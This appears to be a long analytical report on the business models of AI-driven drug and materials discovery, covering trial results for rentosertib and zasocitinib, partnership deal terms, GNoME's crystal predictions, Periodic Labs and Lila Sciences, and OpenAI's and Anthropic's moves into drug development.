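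Insilico's most important drug is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Rentosertib is a better test of AI discovery than REC-4881 because Insilico used its software both to pick the target, TNIK, a protein few people had linked to the disease, and to design the molecule.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase 2a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to twelve weeks of placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

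Most of the attention went to a secondary result, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Existing drugs for this disease only slow the decline, so an increase would be remarkable. But the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the top dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for placebo, so the two overlap. Trials that win approval in this disease usually run for a year and enrol hundreds of patients, and a promising early signal can fade with longer follow-up, as it did for REC-994.

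### Schrödinger

Schrödinger, whose FEP+ simulation software competed with IsoDDE at predicting binding affinity, has sold programs to chemists for decades. It also discovers drugs for partners and for companies it helped found. Its software revenue grew from $159 million in 2023 to $180 million in 2024, while its drug discovery revenue fell from $57.5 million to $27 million.

The quarterly swings are wider. In the third quarter of 2025, discovery revenue was $13.5 million, four times the figure a year earlier, while software revenue rose 28% to $40.9 million, according to Schrödinger (2025). For 2026, Schrödinger (2026) forecast discovery revenue of $55 million to $65 million and software contracts worth $218 million to $228 million a year. Discovery would be roughly a fifth of the total.

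| Company and year | Revenue from partnerships and licences | Revenue from software access | Research and development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, 2025 | $75 million | little or none | $475 million |
| Insilico, 2024 | $86 million, including a little from software | included at left | $92 million |
| Schrödinger, 2024 | $27 million | $180 million | about $200 million |

Schrödinger also made one very large gain from drug discovery that is not counted in its revenue. The company co-founded Nimbus Therapeutics and held shares in it. Nimbus used Schrödinger's software to design zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks an immune protein called TYK2. Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion upfront, and Schrödinger received about $147 million in cash from its shares. That was more than twice its discovery revenue for the year and nearly as much as all its software sales.

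It was also less than 4% of what Takeda paid. Other investors had provided most of the money for Nimbus and its trials, and they received most of the proceeds. An AI lab that contributed only a model and some scientists to such a company should expect a similarly small share.

Schrödinger then tried running its own trials. In late 2024 its chief executive, Ramy Farid, said he looked forward to the first human data from three lead programmes in the coming year (Schrödinger, 2024). In August 2025 the company abandoned one of the three, a leukaemia drug, after two patient deaths that appeared related to the treatment. In November it decided to stop running clinical development alone and to look for partners. Farid expected this and earlier cuts to save about $70 million.

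The company could earn money in either way, and it chose to keep selling access and let others pay for the trials. It had that choice because of its software income. Recursion has no comparable business, so it has to keep finding partners or investors.

### The gap between headline and cash

The oldest of these partnerships have run for nearly five years, long enough to see how much of the announced money arrives.

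| Buyer and seller | Signed | Cash so far | Maximum | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and Genentech, Recursion | 2021 | $216 million | over $12 billion | under 2% |
| Sanofi, Exscientia (now Recursion) | 2022 | $144 million | about $5.2 billion | 2.8% |
| Novartis, Schrödinger | 2024 | $150 million upfront | about $2.4 billion | about 6% |
| AstraZeneca, insitro | 2026 | $40 million upfront | $1.5 billion | 2.7% |

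Most of the cash in the first two rows came at signing. Since then Sanofi has paid $44 million in milestones, less than 1% of the maximum. The Novartis deal has the highest upfront share, but Novartis expanded its use of Schrödinger's software at the same time, so it was buying software as well as drug discovery.

Roche and Genentech would pay the full $12 billion only if they started 40 drug programmes and every one succeeded in trials and then sold well, and they have started two. Neither side has much reason to announce a lower maximum, because a high one costs the buyer nothing unless the drugs succeed and makes the seller look valuable to investors.

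Ilancheran (2026) reviewed 50 deals disclosed between January and mid-October 2026 for *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* and found that most headline values depend on future milestones. About 64% of the deals were for discovery and choosing targets. She also sees drug companies moving towards paying for AI by usage, and by outcome where the task is clearly defined, but says outcome pricing is much harder to apply in discovery. Neither side may know for ten years whether the outcome of a discovery deal was good. The AstraZeneca deal shows how early buyers come in. According to pharmaphorum, AstraZeneca wants insitro to find new targets for liver and heart disease and identify lead molecules, and will run any trials itself.

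### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the best-known count of how many molecules from AI-focused biotechs succeeded in each phase. In phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules (88%) succeeded, compared with the paper's estimated industry average of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for ordinary drugs.

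With only four successes in ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The count also mixes molecules that AI designed with old ones for which AI found a new use, and the old ones may already have passed safety tests.

The pattern does make sense, though. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which design software can improve. Phase 2 tests whether the drug acts on the right target, and a better-designed molecule won't help if the target is wrong.

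Little had changed by July 2026. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs still tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage might not hold up in later testing. It also notes that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified using AI, failed to get beyond an early trial.

No new medicine discovered by AI appears to have won approval by early December 2026. The closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which beat Bristol Myers Squibb's rival pill Sotyktu in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, 2026, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*) and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum,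 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

If zasocitinib is approved, whether it counts as the first AI drug depends on the definition, because Schrödinger's method relies heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind and uses machine learning to help search through candidates. Its target, TYK2, was already known, and Sotyktu already blocks it. So zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule, but little evidence that they can find new causes of disease.

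### Why faster design has not brought faster money

Recursion says that its advanced candidates took about 17 months and 330 synthesised compounds each, compared with industry averages of 42 months and more than 2,500 compounds. Even if those figures are right, the saving is 25 months, or about a sixth of the 12 to 15 years that a drug often needs.

Trials of REC-617, a cancer drug from Exscientia's side of Recursion, have already lasted more than three times as long as the drug took to design. Chemists had their lead candidate in under 11 months after making only 136 compounds. Patients began taking it in 2023, and Recursion expects early results from combining it with other treatments in the first half of 2027.

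A trial takes time because doctors have to find patients, treat them, and wait to see what happens. If a lung disease progresses over a year, researchers need about a year to see whether a drug slows it, however quickly somebody designed the molecule. Rare side effects turn up only when many people have taken the drug for some time.

AI can help with the first of those steps. Recursion reports that its software agents have contributed to enrolment rates 1.3 to 1.6 times the historical norm. At the top of that range, recruitment that would have taken two years would take 15 months, but treatment and follow-up would take just as long.

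Buyers pay more for a drug after trials because trials remove most of the uncertainty about it. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib after a mid-stage trial had shown that it cleared patients' skin. Upfront payments for molecules untested in people are usually in the tens of millions. The difference reflects both risk and the cost of development. Bilodeau cites an estimate of $2.6 billion to develop a drug, including the cost of failures, and most of the spending comes after the design stage.

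Cheap molecule design could even lower the price of a drug candidate. If a dozen companies can each produce a good molecule for the same target in a year, a drug company can choose among them.

### Could better candidates raise success rates?

Supporters of AI discovery reasonably reply that reducing failures matters more than speed, because most of the cost of an approved drug comes from the ones that failed. If AI produced candidates that failed less often, each would be worth more when the lab offered it for sale, even if trials took just as long.

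There is evidence that choosing better targets makes drugs more likely to succeed. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the link between target and disease. A model that found equally strong evidence for targets that geneticists had missed could be extremely valuable. Roche's phenomaps and rentosertib were both attempts at something like this.

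Phase 2 results would be the clearest test. Researchers would need to list every AI-discovered drug as it entered phase 2, so that companies couldn't leave out the failures later. They would then compare these drugs with others for the same diseases, separating known targets from new ones and molecules that AI designed from those it selected. Without that separation, a company could get a high success rate by making improved versions of drugs that already work.

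The number of trials needed to show that AI improves success rates depends on how much it helps. Suppose 30% of ordinary drugs succeed in phase 2. If AI doubled the rate to 60%, about 20 completed trials would have an 80% chance of showing the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. If AI raised the rate only to 40%, the same chance would require about 170 trials, which would take many years at the pace of the past decade. Upfront payments might give an earlier sign. Drug companies see their partners' candidates and private test results long before the public does. If they believed that these molecules fail less often, competition between them should push the share paid upfront well above 3%.

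## Materials companies: GNoME, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

AI models' discoveries have so far earned less money in materials than in drugs, even though a new battery material needs no clinical trial. Google DeepMind gave away its enormous list of predicted crystals. The two best-known start-ups that came after it, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, have together raised about $1.6 billion, but neither has published any revenue figures.

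### GNoME's list of crystals

DeepMind described GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) in *Nature* in November 2023. The model predicts whether a crystal, a repeating pattern of atoms, would be stable if made.

The researchers generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by trying random arrangements of the atoms in a chemical formula. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy based on which atoms were next to each other. The researchers then checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory, a much slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, and retrained the network on the results. For candidates made by swapping elements, the share of the network's picks that passed this check rose from under 6% to over 80% over several rounds.

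To pass, a crystal had to be stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms in the same proportions has a lower energy. For example, a crystal with an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom is stable by 0.05 if the best competing mixture has −1.95, but it no longer counts as stable if someone later finds a mixture at −2.03. GNoME therefore has two totals. About 2.2 million structures were stable compared with the compounds known beforehand, but only 381,000 were still stable once the researchers also compared them with one another. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

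DeepMind put the 381,000 stable materials GNoME predicted in a free database, on terms that bar commercial use, and kept the trained network private. GNoME therefore counts as a closed model, but it has produced no revenue from discoveries.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined DeepMind's list for the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were known compounds with one element swapped for a chemically similar one, which a chemist could have guessed. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are impractical for use in products. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", because DeepMind had not shown that most of the compounds had a useful function.

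A subtler problem is that the calculation treats a crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. In a real crystal made in a furnace, similar atoms often sit in each other's places at random. An entry can therefore look new only because the calculation gave fixed positions to atoms that are randomly mixed in the real material.

DeepMind's best reply was that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the predictions can be right. But these are 0.2% of the list, and the laboratories made them without GNoME's help.

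Even a correct entry needs much more work before it becomes a product. It gives a chemist the positions of the atoms and their energy, so it is more like a protein shape in AlphaFold's free database than a drug candidate. A manufacturer also needs a recipe and proof that the material does some job better than what it buys now. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) lists high cost, poor durability and the difficulty of making enough of a material as the usual reasons why one that did well in the laboratory fails outside it, and GNoME doesn't predict any of them.

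### Automated laboratories

Periodic and Lila both try to close part of this gap by attaching a laboratory to the model. In a search for a solid to replace the flammable liquid in a lithium battery, for example, the model proposes a compound and a recipe, down to which powders to mix and how long to heat them. A robot weighs and mixes the powders and puts them in a furnace. Instruments then identify the crystals in the product with X-rays and measure how easily lithium ions move through it. The model uses the results to choose the next recipe, and from time to time the company retrains the model on everything the laboratory has measured.

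Results from failed experiments are worth keeping because journals rarely publish them, which leaves few examples in the literature for a model to train on. A company with its own laboratory collects data that no competitor can download.

The loop is slow, though. Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic, argues that AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory, according to the title of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). But Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a proposed proof at negligible cost, while each laboratory test in biology is slow, costly and only partly informative. Materials are easier to work with than patients, but they still take time to make.

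Laboratory results can also be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, published its first results alongside GNoME and initially reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, a problem that also affects GNoME's list. The robots had carried out the syntheses well enough, but the software had misinterpreted the results, and a model retrained on such interpretations learns the mistakes. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) raises the same question of trust about laboratories that now run around the clock.

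Speed doesn't remove the need to choose, either. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try everything on GNoME's list.

### Periodic Labs

Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Periodic in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led DeepMind's materials and chemistry team and co-created GNoME, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). One of Periodic's main goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's. Superconductors carry electricity without producing heat, but current ones need extreme cold, which makes them impractical for most equipment.

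Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's $300 million seed round in September 2025, and the other investors included Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Periodic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Eight months later, Periodic was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million more at a $7.5 billion valuation, nearly six times the seed valuation, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation*, which relays Forbes. In *Periodic Labs IPO*, the share broker Forge lists that round as done and total funding as $1.07 billion, which would make the new round about $770 million. Periodic hasn't confirmed these figures.

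*Periodic*, in the newsletter dailydropout, mentions that Periodic Labs has customers in semiconductors, space and defence, but gives no names or prices. Periodic's launch statement described work for a chip manufacturer whose chips were overheating. Periodic was training custom agents to help the manufacturer's engineers make sense of their experimental data. Periodic may well sell a superconductor one day, but the only product it has described in any detail is this one, which is model access tailored to a single customer.

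### Lila Sciences and the Amazon deal

Lila, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works on biology and chemistry as well as materials. Its chief executive, von Maltzahn (2025), writes in *Join Our Mission* that the company spent about three years inside the venture firm Flagship Pioneering before announcing itself with $200 million of seed capital. Lila raised another $350 million that autumn, at a valuation above $1.3 billion.

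According to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, Lila's customers pay for individual discovery projects, and the company plans to sell time in its automated laboratories by subscription or usage. In a separate note, *Lila retains stakes in discoveries*, Sacra's analysts suggest that Lila could keep part of what it finds and collect royalties later.

The one large contract with a public price appears to pay for access to a platform rather than for discoveries. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced Discovery Labs, a programme of up to $100 million in which its research teams will use Lila's models and robots to look for data-centre coolants, lower-carbon fuels, packaging coatings, and ways to avoid the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026) describes the money as a payment to Lila for the use of its platform. As in a drug deal,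 the published figure is a maximum, and nobody has said how much is guaranteed. Lila also uses Amazon as its main cloud provider, so some of the money will presumably return to Amazon.

Reports differ on who keeps the discoveries. 中财网's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026) cites an Amazon executive as saying that all findings and intellectual property will belong to Amazon. Faisal's *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Amazon will own them "through a perpetual licence". Lila might still own a new coolant and be able to license it to Microsoft if Amazon only holds a licence, but if Amazon owns the patents, Lila has sold its research as a service and has no rights left to license.

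Lila is moving towards selling access. Amazon is preparing to let drugmakers, chemical companies and others run Lila's technology inside their own Amazon cloud accounts, starting in the second half of 2027. Von Maltzahn also told AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that Lila was building scientific agents for large research companies. So unlike Isomorphic, neither Lila nor Periodic sells only discoveries.

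### Why a material earns less than a drug

It makes sense for these companies to charge for the search instead of waiting for income from a finished material, which can take years to reach the market. A drug may take just as long, but drug companies will pay tens of millions of dollars for a promising molecule years before it goes on sale. Few manufacturers pay similar amounts for a material at that stage.

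The first obstacle is scale, since a robot makes a few grams of a material and a battery factory needs thousands of tonnes. Cheap industrial ingredients contain impurities that the laboratory's did not, and a recipe that needs a day in the furnace may be too expensive. Testing whether the recipe works at scale requires a pilot plant. Drug companies face this problem too, but they can tolerate a less efficient recipe because a pill contains only milligrams of an expensive substance.

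Then every customer has to test the material in its own product. Drug approval opens a whole country's market at once, but a supplier of chip materials or aircraft alloys has to persuade manufacturers one at a time. Each may spend years on testing, because a bad batch could ruin products worth far more than the material. Amazon's programme will count a coolant as a discovery only if it stays stable at the scale of a full data centre, a sensible requirement that is hard for sellers to meet.

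Price is an even bigger problem. The owner of the only drug for a disease can charge a great deal for it, but a new material usually replaces something that already works. If the old coolant costs $10 a litre and the new one saves $3 of electricity over its life, no customer will pay more than $13, and most will want to keep some of the saving. The makers of the old coolant can also cut their prices. Better targets are replacements for materials that are very expensive today. John Gregoire, who runs physical sciences at Lila, gives the example of a catalyst for making hydrogen without iridium, a metal that Giacobone describes as more valuable than gold.

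Patents also protect materials less well than drugs. A rival can sometimes avoid the claims of an alloy patent by adjusting the proportions or adding a little of another element. It then only has to convince customers, whereas a rival who changes one atom of a drug has to run its own clinical trials. If the invention is a way of making the material, the owner may never learn whether a competitor is using it.

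In a hypothetical deal, a lab licenses a battery material for $2 million upfront and a 3% royalty. The first customer buys it after eight years of scale-up and testing, and by year 10 sales reach $200 million a year, which earns the lab $6 million a year. The hypothetical liver drug had paid its lab $400 million by year 10, with $80 million a year in royalties to come. The battery material would need sales of about $2.7 billion a year to match that royalty.

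A material can be widely used without earning licence fees on much of its production. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas developed lithium iron phosphate in the 1990s, and it now goes into nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries by capacity. Chinese manufacturers make almost all of it, and for years an agreement with the patent holders let them produce it for their home market without paying licence fees.

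### Universal Display, a material that paid

The American company Universal Display is the most encouraging counterexample. It owns patents on phosphorescent emitters, the compounds that produce red and green light in most high-end phone screens. In an ordinary organic emitter, only about a quarter of the electrical excitations can turn into light. In 1998 Stephen Forrest of Princeton, Mark Thompson of the University of Southern California and their colleagues showed that adding a heavy metal atom lets the other three-quarters produce light too. The same current can then produce up to four times as much light, which is valuable in battery-powered devices.

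In 2024 the company received more than $260 million in royalties and licence fees, and sold about $365 million worth of the emitters. This is an exceptional result for a material, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in as much as that year's royalties and licence fees in about three days.

Universal Display avoided most of the usual obstacles. A screen needs only a very thin layer of emitter, so nobody had to produce thousands of tonnes of it, and its cost hardly affects the price of a phone. No cheaper compound was as efficient. A handful of screen makers, led by Samsung, dominate the market, so a few agreements covered most of it.

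Universal Display was founded in 1994 and made its first annual profit in 2011, thirteen years after the discovery. Until then, it funded itself through share sales and research contracts. Its original patents were also not enough. It paid Fujifilm $105 million for a collection of display patents in 2012 and BASF about $96 million for another in 2016, partly to stop rivals from working around its own.

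A superconductor that worked without extreme cold might pay even better, since no other material could replace it. But Universal Display could collect because it controlled the patents. If the Amazon executive's account of the contract is right, Amazon will own any such material from Discovery Labs, and Lila will earn only its fee for the search.

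## OpenAI and Anthropic: a stake in drugs while still selling access

OpenAI and Anthropic already had large businesses when they entered drug discovery. Both sell drug companies access to their models and have looked for a way to earn money from the drugs as well. OpenAI suggested taking a share of what its customers find, while Anthropic has bought two small biotechs and begun developing its own drugs. Neither appears to have earned anything from a drug yet.

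### OpenAI's offer

In a January 2026 post on how OpenAI makes money, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected the company to "share in the value created" as its models moved into drug discovery, energy and financial modelling. On the company's podcast that month, she described a "licensing model" that would give OpenAI a portion of the sales of drugs its AI had helped develop, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*.

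The post set no limit on whose discoveries OpenAI might want a share of, and some reports took it to include those of individual users. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this on X, explaining that Friar was referring to large organisations that had shown interest in licensing or partnerships based on intellectual property. Any such deal would be a bespoke agreement with one company, and OpenAI wasn't making any yet, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

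Altman's remark about royalties followed on 3 February, at a Cisco conference in San Francisco. He also said OpenAI might invest in companies that used its models heavily to look for drugs, according to Bloomberg Law.

OpenAI had no royalty deals then, and no drug company appears to have publicly agreed to one since. The most likely candidate is Novo Nordisk, which announced its partnership with OpenAI on 14 April. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) reports that Novo did not disclose the financial terms. The Daily Upside asked both companies whether the deal followed Friar's model, and neither replied. OpenAI also had earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio.

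A royalty would fit the Novo partnership badly. Novo plans to use OpenAI's models in research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and eventually throughout the company. If chemists, factory planners and sales staff all use the same model, it will have helped a little with every drug, and nobody could say how much it contributed to any one of them. A contract could avoid this problem by naming a single research programme and charging a royalty on any drug that comes out of it, however much the model contributed.

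### Would a drug company agree?

Albergotti, writing in Semafor the day after Altman spoke, thought drug companies would refuse to give up a royalty in return for free AI. He compared the offer to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word for a percentage of his next book. He argued that AI can produce plenty of drug candidates that are unlikely to be toxic, and that these do better than others in phase 1 but are no more likely to win approval. He cited Eroom's Law, the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars spent halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. He saw trials as the bottleneck, and though AI might make them somewhat cheaper to run, he expected only marginal gains. He also thought the models would stay inaccurate because biological data are sparse.

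OpenAI and a drug company would find it hard to agree on a price, as a hypothetical example shows. If the company would normally pay $15 million for the AI it uses on one programme, OpenAI could waive that fee in return for a 1% royalty. A drug that sells $1 billion a year for ten years would then earn OpenAI $100 million. But if the programme has a 5% chance of producing such a drug, the royalty is worth $5 million on average, a third of the fee, and it arrives a decade or more later. OpenAI would need a 3% royalty to match the fee on average, and more to make up for the wait. A company the size of Novo would rather pay $15 million now than risk owing $300 million on a successful drug.

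A small biotech that is running out of cash might agree to pay OpenAI through royalties. But a biotech with a very promising drug can usually raise money elsewhere, so the companies most eager to pay this way may have the weakest drugs.

Drug companies have already agreed to pay royalties to AI companies, which is the best reply to Albergotti. In May 2026 the American drug company Incyte agreed to pay Genesis Molecular AI $120 million upfront to work on at least five more targets, with up to $232 million in milestone payments for each programme and royalties on sales, according to BioSpace. In March Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront and royalties that vary with sales, in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). The upfront payment is about 9% of the Incyte deal's maximum value, if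 Incyte chooses only five targets, and 4% of the Lilly deal's. Both are above the roughly 3% that was common in earlier deals.

But Lilly is getting exclusive worldwide rights to potential medicines, and Genesis is working on targets that Incyte chooses. To use Albergotti's comparison, these AI companies are closer to a co-author than to a word processor. OpenAI could probably charge a royalty too if it sold a discovery, such as a molecule that its own staff and agents had designed and tested. The offer Altman described leaves that work to the drug company's scientists, so the comparison with Word is fairly apt, especially since the drug company can buy a similar model from Anthropic or Google.

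Altman had a different defence. Albergotti quotes him as expecting discovery with AI to need so much capital that OpenAI might act as "an investor in some of those cases". An investor doesn't have to contribute any science. Royalty Pharma, an American company, for example, has built a large business by paying cash for a share of future drug sales. OpenAI has already invested in this field, joining Chai Discovery's first funding round in 2024. But computing is only a small part of what a drug costs. A biotech can't pay hospitals for a trial with free use of a model, so OpenAI would have to put in cash to earn a large share.

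Albergotti's argument would also weaken if AI made trials more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan thinks new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. A company would then need about six candidates per approval instead of twelve, and a royalty of a few percent would look cheap. But this is only a forecast, and the few phase 2 results so far don't support it.

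### Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic's first large purchase in the field was Coefficient Bio, a start-up founded the previous autumn. It paid about $400 million, according to an unnamed source cited by Muppidi and Palazzolo in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. That is nearly five times what Isomorphic received upfront from Lilly and Novartis, but less than five days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Coefficient was building a platform for AI to plan drug research and manage dealings with regulators. Its staff joined the Anthropic group that makes tools for the biotech industry, so the purchase was at least partly meant to improve the products Anthropic sells.

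In June Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers built around its model. It also announced that it would develop drugs itself, up to the start of human trials, for diseases the industry considers unprofitable. By September it had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed this in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine became public in October. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, now works at Anthropic and plans to start several more programmes there.

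Anthropic can afford to keep these drugs for itself. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion in cash before it listed its shares. A programme that costs $500 million by approval, as assumed for the liver drug, would use about 0.4% of that. Unlike Recursion, Anthropic doesn't need partners to pay for its trials, though it also needs the cash for computing.

### The muscular dystrophy experiment

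Muscular dystrophies are inherited diseases in which the muscles waste away, usually because a faulty gene leaves muscle cells without a protein they need. Mithril was working on two rare forms that affect children, and got as far as testing a treatment for one of them in mice. 龙 calls the first results positive but doesn't give the number of animals or the outcomes.

Without those details, it is hard to tell from the results whether the treatment will work. In a typical experiment, researchers breed mice with the same faulty gene, treat some of them, and give the rest an inactive injection. They then compare the animals' grip strength, muscle damage and levels of the missing protein. Because mice vary a good deal, researchers with five in each group can reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as the normal spread between animals, while twenty in each group lets them detect one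 less than half that size. The type of improvement also matters, because a treatment may restore some of the missing protein without making the animal any stronger.

Even a drug that works well in mice can fail in people. The mice that researchers most often use to study Duchenne, the most common muscular dystrophy in children, lack the same protein as patients but have a much milder disease. Summit Therapeutics' drug ezutromid helped these mice but failed a trial in boys with Duchenne in 2018.

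Anthropic says human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest, if the treatment continues to do well. That is at least two years after the October announcement, longer than Mithril took to get from an idea to tests in mice. Claude can do much of a small company's paperwork, but it can't shorten a safety study in which animals have to receive a drug for months.

### Six partners

In Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), the life sciences team named six organisations with which it had worked over the previous several months. 龙 gives the results:

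| Partner | Use of Claude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | redesigning the genetic instructions for CAR-T cells, immune cells engineered to attack cancer | one design was about 70% shorter than the standard one, and cells made roughly ten times as many receptors |
| Divergence Labs | designing antibodies that strip IgE, a cause of food allergies, from immune cells | about 35,000 designs in a month; in early screening 20 removed IgE, three of them better than the standard drug |
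| BigHat Biosciences | improving drug candidates in an automated laboratory | about 1,010 variants in ten weeks; the best bound more than ten times as tightly |
| Enveda | checking manufacturing documents | Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, and seven they had missed |
| The Column Group | assessing drug targets for a new company, Pleiades | 45 pairs of target and disease assessed |
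| Bristol Myers Squibb | planning early trials and estimating their chance of success | one prompt produced a first analysis that usually takes days |

Enveda's result is the easiest to judge because people had checked the same pages. Claude cut their review time from more than 25 hours to under three, which is useful but doesn't show that a drug works. The Bristol Myers Squibb project is the most relevant to Albergotti's objection because it deals with trials. The two companies plan to expand it in 2027 and to examine whether AI can raise success rates in early development, which they won't know until the trials have run.

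All six partners are using Claude on their own drugs. Divergence's best antibodies have beaten the standard drug in a laboratory screen, so they might fetch as much upfront as the $55 million Genentech paid Earendil. That money would go to Divergence. 龙 mentions no royalty for Anthropic in any of the six partnerships, so Anthropic appears to be selling access while working particularly closely with its customers.

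### Drugs in the share prospectus

In its prospectus, Anthropic puts worldwide spending on medicines at more than $2 trillion in 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Anthropic also says that customers, biotech partners and its own researchers use Claude to discover and develop drugs. It says it is building a biology laboratory and buying Coefficient "to build the best tools for the industry". A company that sells tools is paid from research budgets, which are far smaller than $2 trillion.

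The prospectus also reports discoveries that Anthropic has made itself. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage about a "molecular machine" that Anthropic says might become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for gene editing. Such a tool could bring in money sooner than a drug would, because its owner can license it to companies that run their own trials. In 2023 the drug company Vertex agreed to pay Editas Medicine $50 million upfront, plus yearly fees, for the right to use a gene-editing enzyme in its treatment for sickle cell disease. Licensing a tool would also let Anthropic avoid competing with its customers.

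The passages that pharmaphorum and Turner quote contain no figure for past or expected income from drugs. Drugs are also not among Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the document, and he identifies the core business plan as using AI to build better AI. But CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026), published shortly after the shares began trading, describes curing diseases as the company's plan for sustaining growth and making a profit. Both accounts could be right if most of the money comes from drug companies paying for Claude. MedCity News (2026) describes Anthropic's interest in health care as a way to earn money from more than coding tools. Selling drug companies access to Claude would do that without Anthropic owning any drugs.

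### Competing with customers

Nine of the ten largest drug companies use Claude, according to pharmaphorum. If Anthropic developed a cancer drug, it would probably compete with several of them. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* raises the possibility that drugmakers will see Anthropic as a threat.

Drug companies that use Claude would worry first about secrecy. Bristol Myers Squibb uses it to analyse private data, plan trials and estimate their odds of success. A competitor who saw that work would learn which drugs the company believes in and which it doubts, years before any results came out. Anthropic can promise not to look at such data or train on them, and it can keep its drug developers away from the staff who serve customers. But customers can't easily check that it has done so, and may keep their most valuable projects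 off Claude.

A drug company may also leave for a competing lab. Five months after Novo announced its partnership with OpenAI, it agreed to use Claude Science as well (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). A company that already uses both labs' models can easily move work from one to the other.

Developing its own drugs can leave a lab worse off even if it loses only a few customers as a result. Suppose nine drug companies each pay $50 million a year for access, and the lab starts an internal programme with a 5% chance of producing a drug with sales of $1 billion a year. The programme's expected sales are also $50 million a year, but they would start only after about ten years, and the lab would have to pay for development first. If the programme drives away one customer, the lab starts losing $50 million a year immediately.

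Schrödinger's software revenue kept growing while it developed its own drugs, which suggests that the conflict of interest is manageable. But its customers can run the software on their own computers, so Schrödinger never has to see their molecules. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so using it requires more trust.

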